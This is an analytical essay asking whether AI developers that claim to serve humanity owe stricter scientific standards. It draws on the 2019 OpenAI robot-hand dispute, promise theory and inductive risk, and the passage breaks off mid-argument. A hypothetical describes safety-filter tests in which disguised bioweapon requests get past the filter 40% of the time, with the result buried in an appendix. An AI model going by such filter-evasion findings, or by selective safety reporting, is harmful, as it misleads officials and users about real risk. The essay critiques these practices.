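# Should AI developers that claim to serve humanity meet higher standards of scientific conduct?

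## The question and an early dispute

The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose AI models, and all three say they exist to benefit humanity. They also publish research on what their models can do and how safe those models are. Legislators, investors and journalists rely on this research, often because nobody outside the companies can run the same experiments. The question is whether an organisation that claims to serve humanity therefore owes the public better scientific conduct than a university, an ordinary company or a newspaper does. Scientific conduct here covers how people design, carry out, report, check and correct research, and whether they disclose what they stand to gain from it.

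### The robot hand

A dispute in October 2019 raised most of the question. On 15 October OpenAI, which had begun as a non-profit, published a blog post titled *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). Its researchers wrote that they had "trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". A neural network is a program that learns from data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many readers would take the sentence about the cube to mean that the networks had learned to work out the puzzle.

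Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional piece of software, chose the moves for solving the Rubik's Cube, not the neural networks. The networks had to track the cube and make a five-fingered mechanical hand turn it without dropping it, which is itself a hard problem. OpenAI trained them entirely in simulation, by trial and error. As the networks improved, it kept widening the range of simulated conditions, such as the cube's size and mass and the friction of the fingers, so that they would cope with a real cube they had never handled.

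OpenAI disclosed the division of labour, naming the algorithm in the body of the post and again in a footnote. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) wrote in the accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, that the key problem was "about sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence".

The post also gave success rates of 60% for scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest, which take 26. According to the paper, the team gave each version of the system ten trials on the same randomly drawn scramble. For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as the reverse. The sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the cube. The best version finished in two of its ten trials, which gave the 20% figure, and got at least halfway in six, which gave the 60% figure. With so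 few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 20% rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

Those trials also used a modified cube, with internal sensors that reported the angle of each face over Bluetooth. When the same system had to read the faces from camera images, it got halfway in two trials and finished in none. OpenAI's post listed the sensor cube among its prototypes but didn't say that the 60% and 20% figures depended on it. However, the 20% probably understates how well the hand would have done on a typical scramble, since hardly any scrambles need as many as 26 quarter-turns.

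Criticism began the same day. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the research interesting and said he generally liked demonstrations. But in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, he objected to a pattern in which "weapons-grade press releases" had become the main channel for spreading research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just published a book critical of current AI, criticized the wording. On 19 October he complained that OpenAI had still not changed a "misleading blog post", and attached a comparison of what the company had said and implied with what it had done. He thought the work was impressive but, according to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". On 21 October Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief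 scientist, wrote that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". Marcus denied bad faith and said his criticism was factual.

The two sides contradicted each other on one fact. Marcus wrote that without the sensors the success rate on a full scramble was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, had already conceded that results without sensors were "weaker", but he replied to this claim, "Not true Gary." The paper supports Marcus's figure, with no successes in ten attempts. Ten straight failures don't prove that the hand could never have done it, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%, and Zaremba may have had other runs in mind.

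OpenAI's title was ambiguous, because "solve" can mean working out the answer to a puzzle or bringing the object into its solved state. The claim was true in the second sense, and some people defended the company on this point. Wiltz reported that the most popular comment in one Reddit discussion was that Marcus's summary misled more than the post did. But the other reading was easy to foresee, and the Washington Post ran a headline about a hand that had learned to solve the cube on its own, "just like a human". The newspaper later had to correct the story. Marcus quoted the correction in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, and suspected that few of the people misled by the original ever saw it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that the company was contacting outlets to get inaccurate stories fixed, but OpenAI kept its own title.

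### What the developers have promised

Any university robotics group could have chosen that title and drawn the same complaint. OpenAI differed in how it described itself. In its 2018 Charter, it gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defined artificial general intelligence as largely self-directed AI that does better than people at most economically valuable work. It also wrote: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation, like a trustee's, to put another party's interests before one's own.

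OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission several times. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the versions from its tax returns for 2016 to 2024, in which a non-profit has to describe its mission. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped the sentence on sharing in 2018 and added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity" in 2022. In the return for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

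Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, noticed that "safely" was missing when that return came out in November 2025, and Gioino (2026) reported worries that OpenAI would now put profit ahead of safety. The deletion is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its commitment to safety than it seems, because the remaining sentence is almost exactly the mission as the Charter stated it in 2018, also without "safely", and the Charter dealt with safety separately. The deletions of the promise to share openly and the freedom from financial pressure matter more for scientific conduct, because both directly affect how far outsiders can trust a laboratory's findings.

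In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He kept the mission sentence unchanged and promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Euronews (2026) compared the new principles with the Charter and picked out a passage on society's need to "contend with" each new level of AI capability.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit named in its charter alongside profit. Willison (2026) gives the charter's 2021 wording, which was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the same phrase, hyphenated, is on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares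 to the public. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes among the company's values a resolve to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". But experts told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the company keeps wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

Google DeepMind is part of a conventional company and makes its promise in undated text on its website. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* has the wording "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The company's about page also describes its work as "guided by the scientific method". That phrase is vague, but it is closer to a pledge about research conduct than anything in the current mission sentences of the other two. A promise to benefit humanity does not mention sample sizes or headlines, so anyone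 who derives a scientific duty from it has to supply the steps in between.

### Misconduct, weak practice and Merton's norms

Nobody accused OpenAI of fraud in 2019, and its conduct would not have broken the rules on fraud. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication (making up data), falsification (manipulating the research, or changing or omitting results, so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism. They exempt honest error and differences of opinion. Akkaya and colleagues accurately reported the number of trials, the sensors and the zero result. The problem was how the company presented the work.

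Most complaints about AI research concern weak practice that falls short of misconduct, such as running too few trials, choosing flattering examples, not mentioning limits, or using a title that claims more than the results do. Marcus's essay gives several examples from more than one organisation. Brockman had publicised one judge's fairly kind verdict on an essay written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without mentioning that other judges were much harsher; readers had to follow his link to find out. Marcus also wrote that DeepMind's papers in *Nature* on its Go and StarCraft systems had essentially no discussion of potential limits, though such sections are a staple of serious science. No authority punishes these practices, even though they can leave the public believing something false.

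A scientific practice can be weak even if no rule forbids it. The usual reference point for judging such practices is a 1942 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton, who described four norms that scientists hold one another to. Universalism means that they judge a claim by the same impersonal criteria whoever makes it. Communism, which later writers tend to call "communality", means that findings belong to the whole community and that keeping them secret breaches the norm. Disinterestedness means that the institution of science, through the scrutiny of rivals, deters scientists from bending results to their own advantage, whether or not they are unselfish people. Organised scepticism means that the community withholds belief until it has examined the evidence.

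Lipton's complaint falls under organised scepticism. Liang and Kurenkov noted in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that OpenAI tended to show its work to journalists before most other researchers saw it, so press coverage appeared on the day of the announcement. The public then forms its view before the people able to check the claim can do so. Under universalism, the source of a claim is irrelevant to its truth. This disposes of Sutskever's reply, because Marcus's motives have no bearing on whether a title misleads, even though he did have a book to sell. But the source's mission is then irrelevant too, which is the best short argument against any special standard for AI developers.

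### Higher in what way, and higher than whose?

The strength of that argument depends on what a "higher standard" means. It could mean stricter rules, under which OpenAI might have had to report the number of trials beside the success rate, or record its analysis plan before collecting data, while a university group would not have to do either.

Higher standards could instead mean stricter enforcement of rules that everyone already accepts. Few scientists would defend a misleading title, but hardly anybody checks for one. An outside reviewer who could send the blog post back for a new headline would have enforced the existing rule.

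A higher standard could also mean harsher blame for the same lapse, because the offender had claimed to be better. ControlAI, a campaign group, assigns this kind of blame in *Artificial Guarantees*, a list that contrasts statements by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with their companies' later actions. However, its charges are mostly about lobbying and broken assurances, and hardly at all about research.

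A person can consistently support stricter rules, closer inspection or harsher blame without supporting the other two. Someone might think that OpenAI deserved harsher criticism than a university would have received, and still want the same rules for both. Merton's universalism counts against stricter rules if they demand more evidence for a claim merely because of who is making it. It is a much weaker objection to inspecting some laboratories more closely than others, and it is no objection to harsher blame, because blaming a person or organisation does not affect whether their claim is true.

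Whether a standard is "higher" also depends on the comparison, and OpenAI's conduct over the robot hand looks different against each of the obvious candidates. OpenAI was unusually candid for a company, since few manufacturers launch a product by announcing that it fails four times in five on the hardest task. Universities are a closer match. The paper would have passed as ordinary academic work, and university press offices write eager headlines too. OpenAI compares worst with newsrooms, because the Washington Post publicly corrected its story while the company left its own title unchanged. Marcus did not ask for a special standard. In his essay, he criticizes The Economist, IBM and several eminent academics in the same terms as OpenAI and DeepMind, which suggests that a common standard, if enforced, would have been enough in the cube case.

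### Three possible grounds

If AI developers should still meet a stricter standard in one of these senses, the reason might be their stated mission, since they asked for trust on the basis of a promise and are bound by it. It might be the stakes, since a false assurance that a powerful model is safe could do great harm whether or not its developer claims to serve humanity. Or it might be privileged access, since developers hold the models, training data and internal records. Outsiders often cannot repeat their experiments and have to take their word for the results, as they have had to with several later and more consequential findings.

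The dispute is over whether a developer's stated mission is itself a reason for higher standards. There is reason to suspect that the stakes and the developer's exclusive access to its models are the real reasons. When Altman accepted in his 2026 principles that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", he gave as his reason "the weight of what we are doing". That argument from stakes would apply equally to a rival that built the same models and said its only aim was to make money. Conversely, the eyewear company Warby Parker is also a public benefit corporation, as ABC News pointed out, but there is no campaign for it to preregister its studies. The mission matters in its own right only if it justifies different standards for two developers with equally powerful models and equally exclusive access to them, only one of which has promised to serve humanity.

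## How a stated mission could create a stricter duty

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, publish the same overstated result. Alder's charter commits it to benefiting humanity. Birch has no charter and says openly that it exists to make money. Each sells an AI model with a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. In each company's tests, the filter stops 198 of 200 plainly worded requests but only 30 of 50 disguised ones. Each company states in its report's summary that the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and gives the results for disguised requests only in an appendix.

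Neither company has committed research misconduct, since a patient reader can find the 60% figure for disguised requests. But both summaries mislead, because a person who wants a weapon has good reason to disguise the request. If Alder has behaved worse than Birch, its charter must be the reason. The charter might matter because it is a promise, because people relied on it, because it claims a role that has its own duties, or because it is a boast that makes Alder a hypocrite.

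### Promise

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of why promises bind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks that a promise gives people assurance about what someone will do, and that breaking it wrongs them because the promisor deliberately gave them that assurance. He calls his rule Principle F, and Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes it in full. Person A must do something for person B if six conditions hold:

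1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do it unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants assurance of this.
3. A aims to give that assurance and has good reason to believe that the attempt has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

A then has to perform unless B consents to a release or A has some special justification, such as an emergency.

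OpenAI's Charter fits the first three conditions fairly well. OpenAI wrote "we commit to the following principles" and said the Charter would guide it in acting in humanity's best interests. People who worried about powerful AI wanted that assurance, and OpenAI plainly meant to give it. The last three conditions narrow the audience to people who know about the assurance and know that OpenAI intended it for them. Most of humanity has never read the Charter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes promissory duties as "special" obligations, which a promisor owes only to the people who received the promise. So humanity would benefit from OpenAI's promise, but the right to complain about a breach belongs to a smaller group of recruits, donors, legislators and interested readers. Similarly, if a man promises his friend that he will visit her mother and doesn't go, the friend can complain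 even if her mother never knew of the plan.

Only those people can release the company, and they have no obvious way of doing so together. This matters because developers do revise their principles. Altman has promised to be open about such changes, which means giving notice of them. Scanlon has weaker principles for expectations that people create without promising anything, and *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, points out that a warning can be enough to satisfy them. Principle F, however, requires people to do what they promised. Announcing new principles would therefore be enough if the Charter only describes what OpenAI currently intends, but not if it is a promise.

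An example from Lewinsohn bears on which of these it is. Jacob's father fears his son will join the army. Jacob calms him by giving reasons why he won't: he objects to the war, he has shin splints, and he has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. Later the relationship ends, his opinion of the war changes, and he decides to enlist. Jacob deliberately gave his father welcome assurance, so he seems to satisfy Principle F. Yet Lewinsohn thinks Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had promised to. Lewinsohn concludes that the conditions of Principle F are too easy to meet.

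Like Jacob, developers often explain their reasons without clearly promising anything. In a statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic explains why it believes safety research is urgent and what its strategy is. A reader will expect Anthropic to do safety research because it has reasons to, but those reasons can change. Google DeepMind's mission sentence likewise describes a purpose. OpenAI's "we commit" is much closer to a promise. Lewinsohn accepts that people can promise without using the word "promise" and that the context often leaves it uncertain whether they have, so a company can't settle whether it has promised just by avoiding the word.

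Encarnacion (2024) argues in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* that Scanlon's theory also wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises at all. If a promise binds only when it assures somebody, a developer that had broken its word so often that nobody believed it would not be bound by any new promise. That can't be right, and Encarnacion proposes a modified version of the theory to avoid such results. Public scepticism therefore does not release Alder from its promises.

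Developers are most likely to offer competition as their excuse. Until February 2026 Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, contained a commitment that could have stopped a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company then replaced it with goals it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Lewinsohn considers whether a dramatic, unforeseen change in circumstances might excuse a promisor, as it sometimes does in contract law. But a race between AI companies was hardly unforeseen, since OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it feared one. Kaplan's better argument was that a pause by one company would not make the world safer while the others carried on. Even if he is right about pauses, his argument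 does not apply to research reports. Alder would lose little by moving the 60% figure into its summary, and readers would be better informed whether or not Birch did the same.

### From benefiting humanity to reporting results

Critics can derive a duty about research from such a promise only if they assume that benefiting humanity requires reliable published findings. This is not literally true, since a company could do a great deal of good by selling cheap, useful software and publishing nothing. Publishing can also do harm, and OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published.

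A narrower premise is more plausible. If a developer publishes findings and people use them to decide what to do about AI, unreliable findings will tend to make those decisions worse. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, recalls that energy companies knew about the effects of carbon emissions, and that makers of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, knew that these were dangerous, but they did not make that knowledge public. Strine draws a different duty from this history, arguing that the AI industry's "self-professed commitment to benefiting society" obliges it to accept binding regulation. But the history also supports the narrower premise, because it shows how much harm can follow when a company knows more about its product's dangers than it reports.

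A developer might reply that some falsehoods are useful. Alder's executives could believe that their model is the safest on the market and that a flattering summary will win customers from more dangerous rivals. Or they could exaggerate a risk to get legislators to act. A mission to "benefit humanity" does not, as worded, rule out such well-meant deception.

A company that wants the public to help decide what happens with AI can't also manage what the public believes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both more or less said that they want this. Altman wrote in his 2026 principles that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, should settle the key questions about AI. Anthropic says its research programme on AI's effects on the world is meant to help "governments, and the public make better decisions about AI development". *There's hope in hard questions*, an Anthropic publicity page, connects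 this to the company's legal form: "As a public benefit corporation, we do this work in the open". A developer that openly claimed to know best could still reject the premise that the public should help decide.

Reliable findings can still turn out to be wrong, and a developer that makes an honest mistake has not betrayed anyone. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and he now calls this "a misplaced worry". The complaint against Alder is that it left readers more confident than its own tests justified, even though it had the figure that would have corrected them.

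A vague promise can still rule some things out. If someone promises to look after a neighbour's garden, it's unclear how often they have to water it, but they have broken the promise if everything is dead when the neighbour gets home. Some people will say that "benefiting humanity" is too vague to promise anything, and they have some support from Anthropic, which describes its public benefit purpose as giving its board the "legal latitude" to weigh different interests. But even if Alder's charter can't settle whether it should have tried 50 disguised requests or 500, it can rule out a summary that Alder knew would mislead the people who rely on it to protect the public.

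To establish a more exact duty, critics need more exact commitments, and the developers' missions contain few. Anthropic's motto of "show, don't tell" and its aim of releasing a steady stream of safety research commit it at most to producing research. OpenAI promised in its Charter to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders. That promise is relevant to who should run and report a safety test, but hardly to how they should run it.

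### Reliance and benefits taken

People who acted on what Alder led them to believe can have a complaint against it even if it never promised anything. *The value of a promise* (1992) contrasts two traditional explanations of why promises bind, one based on the expectations they create and the other on what people do in reliance on them. The Pomona College notes retell Scanlon's story of a man who asks someone to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret, although he would behave no differently without the promise. He has assurance but has not relied on it. Conversely, people sometimes rely on a reputation that nobody promised to live up to.

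Developers' missions do seem to have influenced people's decisions. The newsletter The State of AI reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who has since resigned from Anthropic, joined in 2026 because of its safety reputation. According to Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that reputation also helps the company win business customers. Donors who gave OpenAI money under the terms of its 2015 certificate of incorporation relied on its mission even more clearly. The certificate, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to safe AI research and barred private persons from profiting from it.

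Most of this reliance, however, had little to do with published findings. Coxon could complain if the safety work was a sham, and a customer could complain about an unsafe product. For a complaint about scientific conduct, someone must have believed a finding, or checked it less carefully, because of the mission. For example, an official reading both companies' reports might know about Alder's charter, accept its 99% figure without checking it, and approve the model for use in public laboratories. She might be warier of Birch, ask for its full results and find the 60% figure. Alder's summary would then have done more harm than Birch's, although the wording is identical.

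Alder owed this official a warning before she acted, and should have given it by reporting the 60% figure next to the 99% figure. How often a stated mission leads readers to rely on a company's claims is an empirical question. If most officials already discount what companies with charters tell them, reliance adds little to Alder's duty. The duty can also arise without a charter. If Birch had advertised its testing as the most rigorous in the industry, and the official had trusted it for that reason, Birch would owe her the same warning.

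A related argument is that a company that has benefited from its mission should, in fairness, accept the burdens. The State of AI calls Anthropic's habit of warning about AI while building it "commercially useful". But the stance may also hurt the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic has told investors its position on safety could bring heavier scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. Companies list all sorts of risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence that the stance does the business more harm than good. The fairness argument also applies only to safety claims. If customers came to Anthropic for safety, it would be unfair to give them unreliable safety claims, but they did not pay for higher standards in the rest of its research.

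A company can also owe different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company wants to claim a "Big Mission" and still sound as much as possible like a normal company. Investors who read the filing learn that directors have to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, but people who have seen only the publicity have not had that warning.

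### Role

A lifeguard has to attempt a rescue that another swimmer could leave to someone else. The duty comes with the job, and the purpose of the job determines what the duty covers. OpenAI claimed a similar role when it wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Trustees, who also have fiduciary duties, must avoid conflicts of interest and give accurate accounts.

If a developer sincerely presents itself as humanity's trustee, that bears on its scientific conduct more directly than a promise to do good, because trustees already have a duty to report honestly. The developer's safety reports would be its accounts. A trustee who described the fund's good investments in a covering letter and put the bad ones in an appendix would be failing the beneficiaries, even if every number were right. Beneficiaries can normally also ask to see the books, so the public would have some claim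 to have outsiders inspect the developer's tests.

Humanity never appointed OpenAI and cannot dismiss it, which makes it hard to describe OpenAI as humanity's fiduciary. People sometimes acquire duties by appointing themselves, though. A bystander who takes charge at an accident and sends everyone else away owes the injured more care than a passer-by does, because they have lost other help. A developer is in the same position only if others stood back because it said it would look after humanity's interests. In that case the argument depends on reliance again, and the word "fiduciary" adds little.

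OpenAI's origins give its critics a stronger argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders chose a non-profit with "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". On that view, OpenAI was actually set up to act as a trustee for the public. It has since restructured into a for-profit company, and Gioino points out that investors who receive a share of its profits now sit on the board. A trustee should avoid that sort of conflict of interest, or at least disclose it.

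Anthropic's role is more limited. According to its share filing, its directors have to consider profit, the public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Because they must balance humanity's interests against those of stockholders, they are not humanity's trustees in the ordinary sense, but they still have duties. Strine, who favours companies of this type, argues that directors can't respect other people's interests without finding out how the company affects them, and he rejects ignorance as a defence. By that argument, Anthropic's directors would have to know whether its safety reports are misleading. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. These trustees come closer to a fiduciary's role, but their job is to choose directors, not to check research.

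Alder and Birch do share one role, that of a scientist, which they took on by publishing, whatever they had said about humanity. Anyone who publishes a report with test sets and success rates is presenting the work as science, and readers can expect them to follow scientific practice. A scientist's duties also give much more guidance than those of a trustee for the human race on most research questions, such as how many requests to test and which results belong in the summary.

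### Hypocrisy

Alder may also be a hypocrite, which is harder to say of Birch. The philosophers Isserow and Klein propose that hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority. A gap between words and deeds is not enough because, as they note, people also change their minds or give in to weakness. On another theory, the moral equality account, hypocrites lose the standing to blame others because they make an exception for themselves, which implicitly denies that people are moral equals. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this theory against philosophers who think hypocrites lose their standing for some other reason.

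On either theory, Alder would have to do more than fall short of its charter to count as a hypocrite. If it attacked Birch for burying the disguised requests in an appendix, it would lose its standing to blame Birch. If it urged legislators to believe its safety claims because of its charter, it would be claiming an authority that its own summary had undermined. But the resulting duty is weak, because Alder can meet it either by improving its reports or by no longer lecturing people. Alder's hypocrisy also would not make Birch's summary any less misleading.

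Recent accusations of this kind have often concerned Anthropic, which has made safety part of its brand. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the non-profit Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement on the gap between that branding and the company's behaviour. The signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, argued that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" as marketing and was now dropping it.

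The case is not clear-cut by Isserow and Klein's test. A company that believes a dangerous technology is coming anyway can both warn about it and build it without contradicting itself. Kaplan also publicly gave his reasons for weakening the safety framework, which looks more like a change of mind than a deception. Coxon, who had little reason to flatter his former employer, called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. These accusations are also about what Anthropic builds, not how it does research. To show hypocrisy about scientific conduct, a critic would need a case in which a developer demanded a standard of evidence from others that it did not meet itself.

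### Judging a finding and judging its author

Under Merton's norm of universalism, Alder's charter has no bearing on whether its filter works. The evidence for each company's filter is 250 requests. A critic who accepted Birch's results but wanted another 500 requests from Alder only because of its charter would be breaking the norm for no good reason. The stakes might justify more tests, but both filters would then need them.

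Whether Alder behaved well is a separate question, and it does depend on what Alder had led people to expect. Journals make the same distinction when they censure an author for hiding a conflict of interest without concluding that the result is false. The arguments from promise, reliance, role and hypocrisy all concern Alder's conduct, so universalism does not refute them.

This separation is harder to keep up when outsiders can't repeat the tests, because they then have to consider how far they trust the author. When Merton called personal attributes irrelevant, he had in mind characteristics such as race, nationality and religion, not financial interests. A financial stake can affect how someone reports a result, and a journal that asks every author to declare one treats them all alike. A stated mission is much weaker evidence of how a company will report its results, since any company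 can write one. If universalism bars readers from being more suspicious of Alder's findings because of its charter, it also bars Alder from asking them to believe the findings more readily for that reason.

A stated mission can strengthen the duty of honesty that everyone already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle's description of the truthful man, who tells the truth even where nothing is at stake and "inclines rather to understate" it. Alder and Birch have both failed by that standard, with or without a charter. But Alder has also broken its word to those it had assured. Witnesses ought to tell the truth even before they take an oath, but lying after taking one is worse. In the same way, Alder's commitment makes it worse that it misled its readers.

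The strongest practical objection is that Birch is held to a lower standard just because it promised nothing. All voluntary duties work this way, and we don't call marriage vows unfair because they don't bind single people. But public rules shouldn't work this way, especially if companies would respond by promising less. Strine argues, in discussing corporate reporting, that the same requirements should apply to all comparable companies because "what matters is the level of impact". That is a good reason to base any compulsory standard on what a company's models can do. Alder's charter can then add further duties, but Birch would have to meet the standard even without a charter.

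Both companies should now put the 60% figure in their summaries and alert anyone who may have acted on the old version. If both refuse, both deserve blame for misleading their readers, and Alder also deserves blame for breaking its word. Alder's staff, its donors and the official who trusted it would have complaints of their own, and deleting the charter afterwards would not remove them. But the charter does not oblige Alder to run more tests than Birch or to record its plans in advance, unless Alder wrote those requirements into it.

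## How high stakes change the evidence a claim needs

The stakes might settle whether Alder should have tested its filter on 50 disguised requests or 500, which the company's charter could not. If a false claim about the filter could help someone build a biological weapon, people have reason to want more evidence for that claim than for one about how well the model summarises emails. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

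### Rudner, Jeffrey and the rat livers

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) reasoned that because scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a significance level, which the data don't determine. At the customary 5% level, they will mistake chance for a real effect one time in twenty when there is no effect. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered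 the question in those terms.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children has to be surer that the batch is clean than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist declares it clean by the vet's standard, she puts children at risk, but if she rejects it by the physician's standard, the vet may throw away usable vaccine. If she reports the probability that the batch is clean, the physician and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

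On Jeffrey's view, Alder should publish its results for plain and disguised requests and let its customers decide whether to call the system safe. Some AI safety researchers have moved in this direction. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying the system carries no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes expressing confidence in that claim as a probability.

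Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990.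 They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review could not readily agree, so they voted. Their reading led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than one who classes them all as cancer. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, but the livers of the high-dose rats showed other damage that revealed their dose. A regulator who received only the final probability would not know how the pathologists had classed the doubtful growths.

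AI developers make similar decisions when they grade a model's answers. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter grader, who flags borderline answers, will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. Alder's 60% figure therefore depends on what somebody at Alder counted as a dangerous answer. Jeffrey's advice is still good, but to follow it Alder would have to publish its grading rules and some of the borderline cases.

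Douglas also argued that because scientists speak with authority, they are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes, as anyone else would be. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she called value-free science unacceptable in fields that inform policy. But she held that while values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

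Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, sides with Rudner on scientists who advise governments, because of the form in which they have to report their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can remove the trade-offs in research. By contrast, *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* maintains that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey, or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that value judgements are needed for deciding how to act but not for deciding what to believe. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey.

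The disagreement matters less for AI developers than for most scientists, because developers also release the models they test. Alder is in the position of both Jeffrey's scientist and his physician. Even if its researchers only report probabilities, its executives have to decide whether the filter is good enough to sell, and Levi would agree that this decision involves values.

### How sure is sure enough

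Suppose an official is deciding whether to rely on a claim that a filter is safe, and that she puts the probability that it is true at p. If she relies on it and it is true, her laboratories gain a benefit, B. If she relies on it and it is false, the result is a loss, L. If she doesn't rely on it, nothing changes. Her expected gain from relying on it is pB and her expected loss is (1 − p)L, so she should rely on it only if

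pB > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(L + B).

If the loss would be as large as the benefit, she needs to be more than 50% sure that the safety claim is true. If the loss would be nine times as large, she needs to be more than 90% sure, and if it would be 99 times as large, more than 99% sure. This 99% is unrelated to the 99% in Alder's summary.

Now suppose that somebody warns her that the filter is dangerous, and let q be the probability that the warning is true. If she heeds a false warning, she pays a cost, C, perhaps a few months' delay. If she ignores a true one, the loss is L. She should act on the warning if

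qL > (1 − q)C, which is the same as q > C/(C + L).

If L is 99 times C, she should act on any warning that is more than 1% likely to be true.

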